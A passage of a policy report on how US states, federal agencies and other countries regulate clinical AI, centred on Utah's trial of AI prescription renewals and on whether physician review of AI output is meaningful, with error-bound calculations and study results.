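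The institute defends this as protection against a "turf war", and that danger is real. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a board of mostly practising dentists that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that such a board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A medical board that kept AI out could face the same challenge. Bihorac answers that the model act's cap on damages and its duties for insurers serve the economic interests of AI companies. Each side is right about the other's economic interests, which is a reason to give neither a veto.

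The act also fits poorly with its main argument. It presents licensing as the cure for unregulated consumer apps but exempts AI that only advises patients about chronic or non-critical conditions. The exemption depends on how the condition looks at the time, not on the later diagnosis. If the hairdresser's month of heartburn turned out to be heart disease, an app that had reasonably treated it as minor would have been exempt throughout.

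A physician would remain as the company's medical director, overseeing the AI's scope, its safety rules and how it hands patients off to people, but she would not decide individual cases. This arrangement keeps a role for the profession but ends physician primacy, and unions have objected to it. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* quotes nurses and physicians who fear that AI would take over work that licensed clinicians now do.

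No state has adopted the act. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The Iowa bill used the same category of provider. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft from ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among conservative legislators, has the same opening text. Bihorac expects more such bills in 2027.

### Prescribing and heart failure

A state licence might not be enough for an AI to prescribe. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, which would allow an AI to count as such a practitioner. The AI would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved,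 cleared or authorised it as a device.

The bill is a few lines long. It would not require states to let AI prescribe, and it sets no rules on supervision, which drugs are suitable or who pays for mistakes. A state could require a physician to approve every AI prescription, or require no approval at all. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023. The current bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. Utah is already testing AI prescription renewals under a waiver of its own rules.

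H.R. 238 is stricter than the Cicero model act in one respect. The model act describes clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device, and it offers one class of licence on that basis. A company with only that licence would fail the bill's second condition. Even without the bill, a state can't exempt a product from federal device law, so a company that relied on the model act's description could hold a valid state licence and still need the FDA's permission to sell.

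Other parts of the federal government are trying to develop autonomous AI. In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds risky medical research, opened a programme called ADVOCATE, seeking teams to build an AI agent that can manage patients with heart failure between appointments and get FDA authorisation. Heart failure suits this because patients can weigh themselves every day and their drugs need frequent adjustment. The programme also calls for a second AI to supervise the first, a job that most of the laws above would give to a clinician.

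A research programme does not change licensing law, so an AI agent would still need a state's permission to adjust a patient's diuretic without a physician's order. But if the programme succeeds, legislators will be deciding on a product backed by federal money and trial results, which will be harder to refuse than a hypothetical one.

Some researchers want Congress to settle the matter. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one proposes a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous AI against a performance standard. The Trump administration considers some state AI laws too burdensome and has urged Congress to override them. KFF thinks Congress is less likely to pass broad legislation of that kind once Democrats take control in January.

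### Software that a physician can check

The FDA already uses the physician's ability to check as a legal boundary. Under a federal statute of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the FDA then doesn't review it before it goes on sale. The agency's guidance of January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how it applies them:

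- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and not to the patient.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads the electrocardiogram of the man with chest pain is a device, no matter how well the physician can check it, but a program that reads the nurse's notes and lists possible diagnoses with its reasons may not be one. The second program would be a device if it gave its list to the patient. The FDA has also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review its output.

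The new guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version. Under the older version, software that gave a single recommendation was generally a device, because a clinician shown only one option is more likely to accept it. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

This arrangement gives developers a reason to keep a physician involved. They avoid a federal review that may take months if she can check the software's recommendation, but they need the review if the AI acts alone. The exemption therefore replaces the government's check with hers, and it applies even if she never checks. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists went along with wrong suggestions even though they could see the whole image.

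Language models make the fourth condition harder to apply. A model can write out reasons for its recommendation and cite a guideline. The physician can check whether the guideline exists and fits the patient, but not whether those reasons produced the recommendation.

### Rules outside the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They are also supposed to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not reduce it much. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

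Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to be a physician or to approve each decision before it takes effect. Under this article alone, a hospital could let an AI discharge patients while a trained person watched and could intervene. The duties aren't yet in force for medical AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

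The EU lets each country decide who may practise medicine. In Italy, Article 7 of Law 132 of 2025 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision always belongs to members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know when AI is used. No other text in this comparison states physician primacy so plainly or generally. But the article doesn't define what counts as deciding, so an Italian physician who accepts every recommendation has formally made every decision.

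France is known for its "human guarantee", a phrase from the debate before its 2021 bioethics law. The article that the law added to the Public Health Code requires less than the phrase suggests. A health professional who uses a device based on machine learning must make sure that the patient knows about it and learns what it concluded. The professional must have access to the data and the results, and the developer must make sure that users can understand how the device works. These duties help a physician who wants to question an AI, but they don't forbid her to follow it blindly.

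China has the most direct prohibitions. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on online medicine forbid using AI to replace a physician in a consultation or to generate prescriptions automatically. The physician who sees the patient must write the prescription herself. The rules cover online diagnosis and treatment by medical institutions, so a company whose app gives general health advice can stay outside them and refer users to a physician when they need a drug.

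| Text | Who must decide or oversee | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1979 | A licensed clinician, who must be able to use her own judgement | Hospitals, clinics and medical offices | Approval without thought |
| EU, Article 14 | A competent person, who can intervene | Makers of high-risk AI, with related duties for hospitals | Decisions that nobody approves one by one |
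| Italy, Law 132 | A physician, always | The medical profession and those who use AI in care | What counts as deciding |
| France, law of 2021 | Whoever uses the device | Health professionals and developers | Following the AI without question |
| China, rules of 2022 | The physician who sees the patient | Providers of online diagnosis and treatment | General health advice from an app |

Italy and China protect the role of physicians in particular, while the EU and California require only a competent human. China's rule on prescriptions is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can ask who wrote a prescription. Nobody has compared patients' health under these rules, so the table can't show which is best.

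### The signature and the judgement

Two American texts address more directly what a physician does before she signs. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment on certain conditions. JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* describes one condition as a duty to review every AI recommendation personally before making a clinical decision. The AMA describes a weaker condition, under which the practitioner must review AI-created records in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A physician can meet a standard for records by correcting the note, regardless of what she thought about the diagnosis.

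Mississippi's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to approve any AI output that contributes materially to a diagnosis, an order or a treatment plan. The hospital would have to keep tamper-resistant logs that record which clinician reviewed the output. If the man with chest pain died at home, his widow's lawyer could learn from the log who had approved the discharge.

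Law is good at enforcing a requirement that a physician sign. A pharmacist can refuse a prescription that no physician has signed, an insurer's auditor can count coverage denials that lack a clinician's name, and a court can stop a company that has no licensed person. Requiring a physician's signature also ensures that there is someone a patient can find and a board can discipline. This accountability would remain even as AI models improve, and it is worth having even if the physician sometimes signs too quickly.

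The law can't directly enforce the judgement behind a physician's signature. The April version of AB 1979 required that judgement, but an inspector would have had to prove that a physician who agreed with the AI hadn't thought about the patient first. Her agreement looks the same whether or not she did, and a careful physician will agree more often as the AI becomes more accurate. A legislature could make her write down her reasons for each approval, but the AI that drafted the discharge could draft those too.

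## The Utah trial of AI prescription renewals

While California legislators were working out how to protect clinicians' judgement, Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic, a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions. Utah thereby let an AI exercise a small power that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, without repealing any law.

### A waiver instead of a new law

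Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends certain rules for a company so that it can try out a product. The office can suspend a rule for up to 12 months if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. It must audit the company during that period, can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and can extend it twice, by a year each time. The act requires the office to consult "relevant agencies" about the terms but doesn't mention licensing boards.

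The office's first agreements were with ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Prescribing was a bigger step. Zach Boyd, the office's director, acknowledged in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that physicians regard the lines around their work as "kind of sacred", but said his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

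Boyd signed the Doctronic agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, along with the director of the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic's chief executive. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the Division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The Division also promised not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, so a physician's name can appear on a prescription she has never seen. Patients keep their right to sue.

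### How a renewal works

The agreement lists 192 drugs. Most treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list ranges from vitamin E to blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

To renew a prescription for a drug such as lisinopril, which treats high blood pressure, a patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the bottle. The AI matches the name on the label to the patient's and looks up their latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It asks why they take the drug, whether it is working, what else they take, and whether they have had side effects, allergies or a change in their health. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The fee at launch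 was $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The AI must pass the patient's request to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if her answers conflict, or if she may be having a complication from the drug. She can also ask for a physician at any point, as can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

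Critics object that a renewal is also a chance to examine the patient. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, where a clinician would have to work out whether the drug had caused it.

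Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood tests or why a hospital changed her treatment. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full health record. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to share it, partly because a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults. The office concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have, but reasons that the list of drugs eligible for renewal already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes blood tests for patients on three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list.

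### A total of 250, or 250 for each group

The agreement gives the AI more freedom in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When a physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

The 250-prescription threshold originally applied to all drugs combined, although Becker's reported in January 2026 that it applied to each class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health drugs. If these classes are the groups, physicians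 will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase one.

The new rule is stricter in that respect but looser in another, because it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A patient who renews three heart drugs would count three times towards the 250, though all three renewals depend on the same medical history.

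In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to AP. It was still in phase one in August. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October. As of December 2026, there is no evidence that Doctronic's AI has renewed a prescription on its own. The trial's first 12 months ended on 24 October, and continuing it required a decision from the office.

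### What 250 clean reviews would prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI might be very safe, or it might have been lucky. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, and each renewal is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

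For 250 renewals, this comes to about 1.2%. An AI that averaged three serious errors per 250 renewals would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the test. At a 1.2% error rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors.

| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
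| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 133 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000 renewals, a regulator would need about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors. If reviewers found one, the regulator would need about 4,750 reviews in total. Pooling nine groups of 250 reviews with no serious errors gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the error rate, but only for the average across the groups. For blood thinners alone, the upper bound would still be 1.2%, because safe renewals of other drugs, such as vitamins, would not lower it.

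These bounds also assume that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they caught only 40%, the AI's true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%. The reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, and they see mainly what the AI has asked, so they may miss a problem if the AI never asked the question that would have revealed it.

The 250 reviews could still expose an AI that often makes bad mistakes, and the 1,000 reviews in phase two would catch more, but only after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy. Physicians also make errors on renewals, so a fair test would compare their error rate with the AI's. According to the office's memo, clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, though precise national data on how closely they look are limited.

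### The first results

In May the state published data from the trial's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It sent the other 28% of cases to a physician. The physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%.

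Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend renewing 720, and physicians would want more information about 65 of those. Without physician review, those 65 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. A second physician looked at such cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. As a result, at least one of the two physicians supported the AI in 97% of its recommendations. That figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician seems to have checked only the disagreements, which could raise the AI's score but not lower it.

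Doctronic's other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more of the requests it had been overly cautious about. This would save patients trouble. But the physicians reviewed the stricter version, and their agreement with it wouldn't show that a more lenient one withholds approval when it should.

About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic gave the office analyses of cases where the AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed, and the worst were classed as "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the service found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and prevent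 the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

The evidence from before the launch came from a company study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The study didn't test renewals, and nobody outside the company had reviewed the paper. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have asked for data on renewals first. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports the legal scholar Michelle Mello's criticism that the state had planned no independent evaluation. The office has since begun an independent review.

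### Who decided and who did not

A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme, according to AP. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, said that he and his colleagues learned of it from news reports in January, more than ten weeks after the signing. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the medical board, but the board had no part in deciding whether to run the trial.

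The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the programme immediately. The letter is dated 20 April, although AP dates it to March. Eleven of the 14 board members signed it, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without a clinician may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

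The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before the launch, and that Boyd had explained it to the board in March. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and said it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

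The state had clinical advisers, so the board was wrong if it meant that no physician had looked at the plan. But the office chose them. A licensing board that learns about a new kind of prescriber from the news has lost control over who may practise, even if a physician must still approve every renewal.

The medical board's protest changed the programme. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for patients on blood thinners. Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital have since come off the list. The medical board now has a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals.

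### The case for automatic renewals

Doctronic and the state argue that patients are being harmed because they run out of medicine. The office's memo cites estimates that not taking drugs as prescribed accounts for about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who can't get an appointment for weeks could renew a prescription in minutes.

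Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 of those deaths. But his examples include people who can't afford the drug, and an AI renewal doesn't make the drug cheaper. The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh make a broader version of this objection in the New England Journal of Medicine. They point out that people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, complicated schedules or trouble understanding their treatment, as Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* reports. After three months, the state reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, since it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

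The state has a stronger argument when it compares Doctronic with existing practice. A Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission or the patient's full record. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people their physicians have never met. It would be odd to hold an AI to a standard that these services don't meet. But the office admits that the comparison is not a complete defence, because a pharmacist can see and talk to the patient.

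Oskowitz goes much further, and has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No published result supports that.

### Federal law

Gerke, Cohen and Parikh doubt that the programme is legal, because Utah's waiver doesn't apply to federal law. If Doctronic's AI is a medical device, the company would normally need the FDA's authorisation even for a trial. Gerke also reads the federal rule on practitioners "licensed by law" as requiring a human to authorise a refill.

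The second objection is weaker while a physician approves each renewal. In phase two, the AI could itself send renewals to the pharmacy with a physician's name attached. The office says a licensed physician still issues the order, either directly or through a protocol physicians have set for the AI. A court would have to decide whether a physician can authorise a refill that way for a patient she knows nothing about.

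The FDA has let the trial go ahead. It declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Physicians who hoped federal law would protect their role would need the FDA or a court to enforce it.

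### From renewals to new prescriptions

By April 2026 Utah had a second renewal agreement, with Legion Health. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for adults in stable health. Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose acne and prescribe a drug that the patient has never taken, which Doctronic may not do.

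Nolla's patients scan their faces with a phone and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. If the physician found no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate is easier to accept for a cream that may redden the skin than 1.2% is for a blood thinner.

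Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews. The profession gained this role only after the state had started the first trial without it. The role is also narrower than physicians' previous role, since the board can advise on a pilot but can't stop it.

Utah has begun to shift authority over prescriptions through waivers, each for one narrow task. Legislators voted in 2024 for a regulatory sandbox open to any industry, and officials chose to use it for prescribing. They granted the first waiver before anyone consulted the licensing board. Each agreement is small enough to seem harmless, and the next company can cite it as a precedent. Physicians at Doctronic still approve every renewal, but the office can end that requirement for a group of drugs without another vote by legislators.

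The office must report to a legislative committee every year and recommend changes to the law. If it grants Doctronic both extensions, the waiver will last until October 2028. Legislators would then have to permanently allow AI to renew prescriptions or take the service away from patients who had relied on it for almost three years.

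## Making physician review a real decision

In Utah, a physician still approves every prescription renewal that Doctronic's AI proposes. Her approval protects patients only if she could have refused, which requires time, the facts of the case and enough skill to see when the AI is wrong. A hospital or company can take these away without changing any rule. It can send her more cases than she can read, judge her by her speed, show her the AI's answer before she has thought about the case, or leave her so long without practice that she no longer recognises a wrong answer.

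### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

The best-documented example of nominal sign-off, in which a physician signs a decision without judging it, is in health insurance. Many US states require an insurer's physician to review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. The records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

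PXDX was a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. Software compared claims with the list and marked the mismatches for denial, and physicians signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna physician said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Former employees said that the physicians saw no patient records. Each month, the physicians got a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One physician denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about three years of full-time work at three minutes per claim.

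One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna physician upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside physician read his record and found the test justified. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal.

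Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that it denied nobody treatment because it reviewed claims after patients had received the care. It also disputed that its physicians refused claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

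PXDX applied a fixed list instead of a model that learns, and it decided who paid for treatment, not who got it. But a hospital could recreate those conditions with an AI that drafts discharges, and staff would be less likely to notice the problem because most of the drafts would be right. A law requiring a physician's review may not prevent this, since Cigna's lawyers had approved PXDX, according to a former company official.

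### How much time a review needs

Suppose a physician can review for six hours a day, with the rest of her shift going to calls, meetings and breaks. That gives her 21,600 seconds to divide among the AI's proposals.

| Decisions a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 40 | 9 minutes |
| 120 | 3 minutes |
| 360 | 1 minute |
| 1,200 | 18 seconds |
| 18,000 | 1.2 seconds |

In 18 seconds she can read the AI's conclusion and perhaps its main reason, but not the patient's record. If she spent only ten seconds on each of 1,100 easy cases, she would have about a minute and three-quarters for each of the other 100. But she would have to decide within ten seconds whether a case was easy, mostly from what the AI had written.

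A hospital with 1,200 proposals a day could employ ten physicians to spend three minutes on each proposal. It could also have one physician check 120 and let the other 1,080 take effect without review, which would make the AI autonomous for 90% of patients. If it assigns all 1,200 to one physician, it gets much the same result but can tell patients that a physician reviews every case.

Three minutes is only an example. Renewing a blood-pressure drug may take less, and sending home the man with chest pain may take much longer. Before setting a daily quota, a hospital could time experienced physicians carefully checking its own cases. The number of physicians it needs is then the number of decisions multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 360.

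### Asking for the physician's view first

A hospital can have the physician record her own decision before she sees the AI's, so that she has to think about the patient without a ready-made answer. The hospital also learns what she would have done alone. If she wrote "admit" and changed her mind after seeing that the AI proposed discharge, somebody can later check whether the change was right.

This may make her less accurate, though. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions clearly improved physicians' accuracy if given before the physicians had formed their own idea, but barely helped afterwards. A physician who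 has written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it.

It also takes away most of the time saved by using AI, because she has to work through the whole case. A hospital could keep more of that saving by hiding the AI's answer in only a random tenth of cases, or 12 of the 120 she reviews in a day. She would get regular practice without AI, and the hospital would have a fair sample of her unaided decisions to compare with the rest. Neither Everett's trial nor the research on timing tested this mixture.

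### Explanations and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of the AI's explanation affects how well physicians use its advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a New England Journal of Medicine picture quiz. Each case included a short history and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

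| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both right | Followed it when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

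Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw the full reasoning rejected wrong advice almost exactly as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

Part of the 12-point gain probably came from the AI, which was right more often when it had to reason in steps. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out the cases in which AI help made the most difference, and another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured the reasoning. A hospital could reasonably choose step-by-step explanations, but it shouldn't count on them to expose the AI's mistakes.

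More worrying, radiologists who were shown the list followed the AI four times out of five when the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options look complete, so a physician stops looking for a sixth. The AI was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with this format, and in four or five with the others, so some of the difference between formats may come from which cases it got wrong. Still, lists of possible diagnoses are common in medicine, and a hospital should test how its own physicians respond to one before it relies on their review.

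### Reviewing an AI's consultation afterwards

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gave the reviewing physician much more than a diagnosis. A version of AMIE interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to tell them what might be wrong or what to do. A second program checked each message for medical advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced physician later read the note and the draft alongside the full transcript. She could edit both and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

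In a study with 60 patients played by actors, the reviewing physicians sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a 20-minute consultation would become a 12-minute review, and a physician could serve five patients in the time she now gives to three. This saving is useful, but far too small for a hospital to justify giving physicians only 18 seconds a case.

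The physicians' edits didn't improve AMIE's diagnoses on average. Independent raters found that the edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and left it about as good in 43. The same physicians also reviewed notes by less experienced physicians, without knowing who or what had written any of the notes. Their edits improved 12 of those 60 diagnoses. The review formula would predict this difference, because AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there were fewer errors to correct and more good diagnoses that an edit could make worse.

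The edits had other purposes too, which makes them a poor test of judgement. Physicians often shortened AMIE's long notes or deleted its reasons for a diagnosis. They also reliably corrected details that it got wrong. In one case AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Some physicians complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly, and they might have made better corrections if they could have called to ask a question.

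Physicians in the study also said that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort, which suggests that careful review is tiring. If a hospital makes the 12-minute figure a quota, the last reviews of the day may be worse than the first. The study could not show this because its 20 physicians shared only 60 cases.

### Sending physicians the doubtful cases

A physician with 1,200 proposals to review could do better if the AI sent her only the ones it was unsure about. If those were a tenth of the total, she would have 120 cases and three minutes for each.

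Suppose the AI makes 60 mistakes in the 1,200 cases, and half of them are among the 120 cases it refers. If the physician corrects 40% of the mistakes referred to her, she corrects 12. To do as well by reviewing all 1,200 cases for 18 seconds each, she would have to correct 20% of the mistakes. But if the AI is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, only about six of the mistakes will be among the 120, and she will correct two or three. A hospital can check this in advance by running the AI on old cases with known outcomes and counting how many of its mistakes it would have referred.

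Referral also means that nobody checks the other 1,080 cases. In the more favourable example, 30 mistakes would reach patients, and no physician would have had a chance to stop them. A legislature that wants physician primacy in every case can't accept this arrangement, however well it uses physicians' time.

Vedadi and colleagues describe a working example from India, a WhatsApp chatbot called ASHABot that takes questions from community health workers with only a few weeks' training. When it can't answer, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and the reply is added to its knowledge base. This shows that a service can build referral into daily work, though ASHABot advises health workers instead of deciding for patients.

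The telehealth company Alan chose closer supervision for its chatbot, Mo. It excludes high-risk conversations and assigns each remaining conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over at any point. This protects patients from mistakes sooner, but the service can grow only as fast as the company can find general practitioners.

### Finding fewer growths after AI arrived

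None of these designs will help if the physician can no longer judge the case. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to exercise it. *Ontological deskilling* describes the usual explanation, which is that clinicians who hand a task to a machine get less practice and less correction, and move from doing the work to supervising it.

American physicians worry more about trainees losing skills than about losing their own. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 physicians in January and early February. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 88% had at least some concern about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about it among today's medical students and residents. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that only 28% were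 concerned about their own skills, though the figure was 35% among physicians early in their careers. The survey measures concern rather than actual skill loss, and people may not notice their own skills fading.

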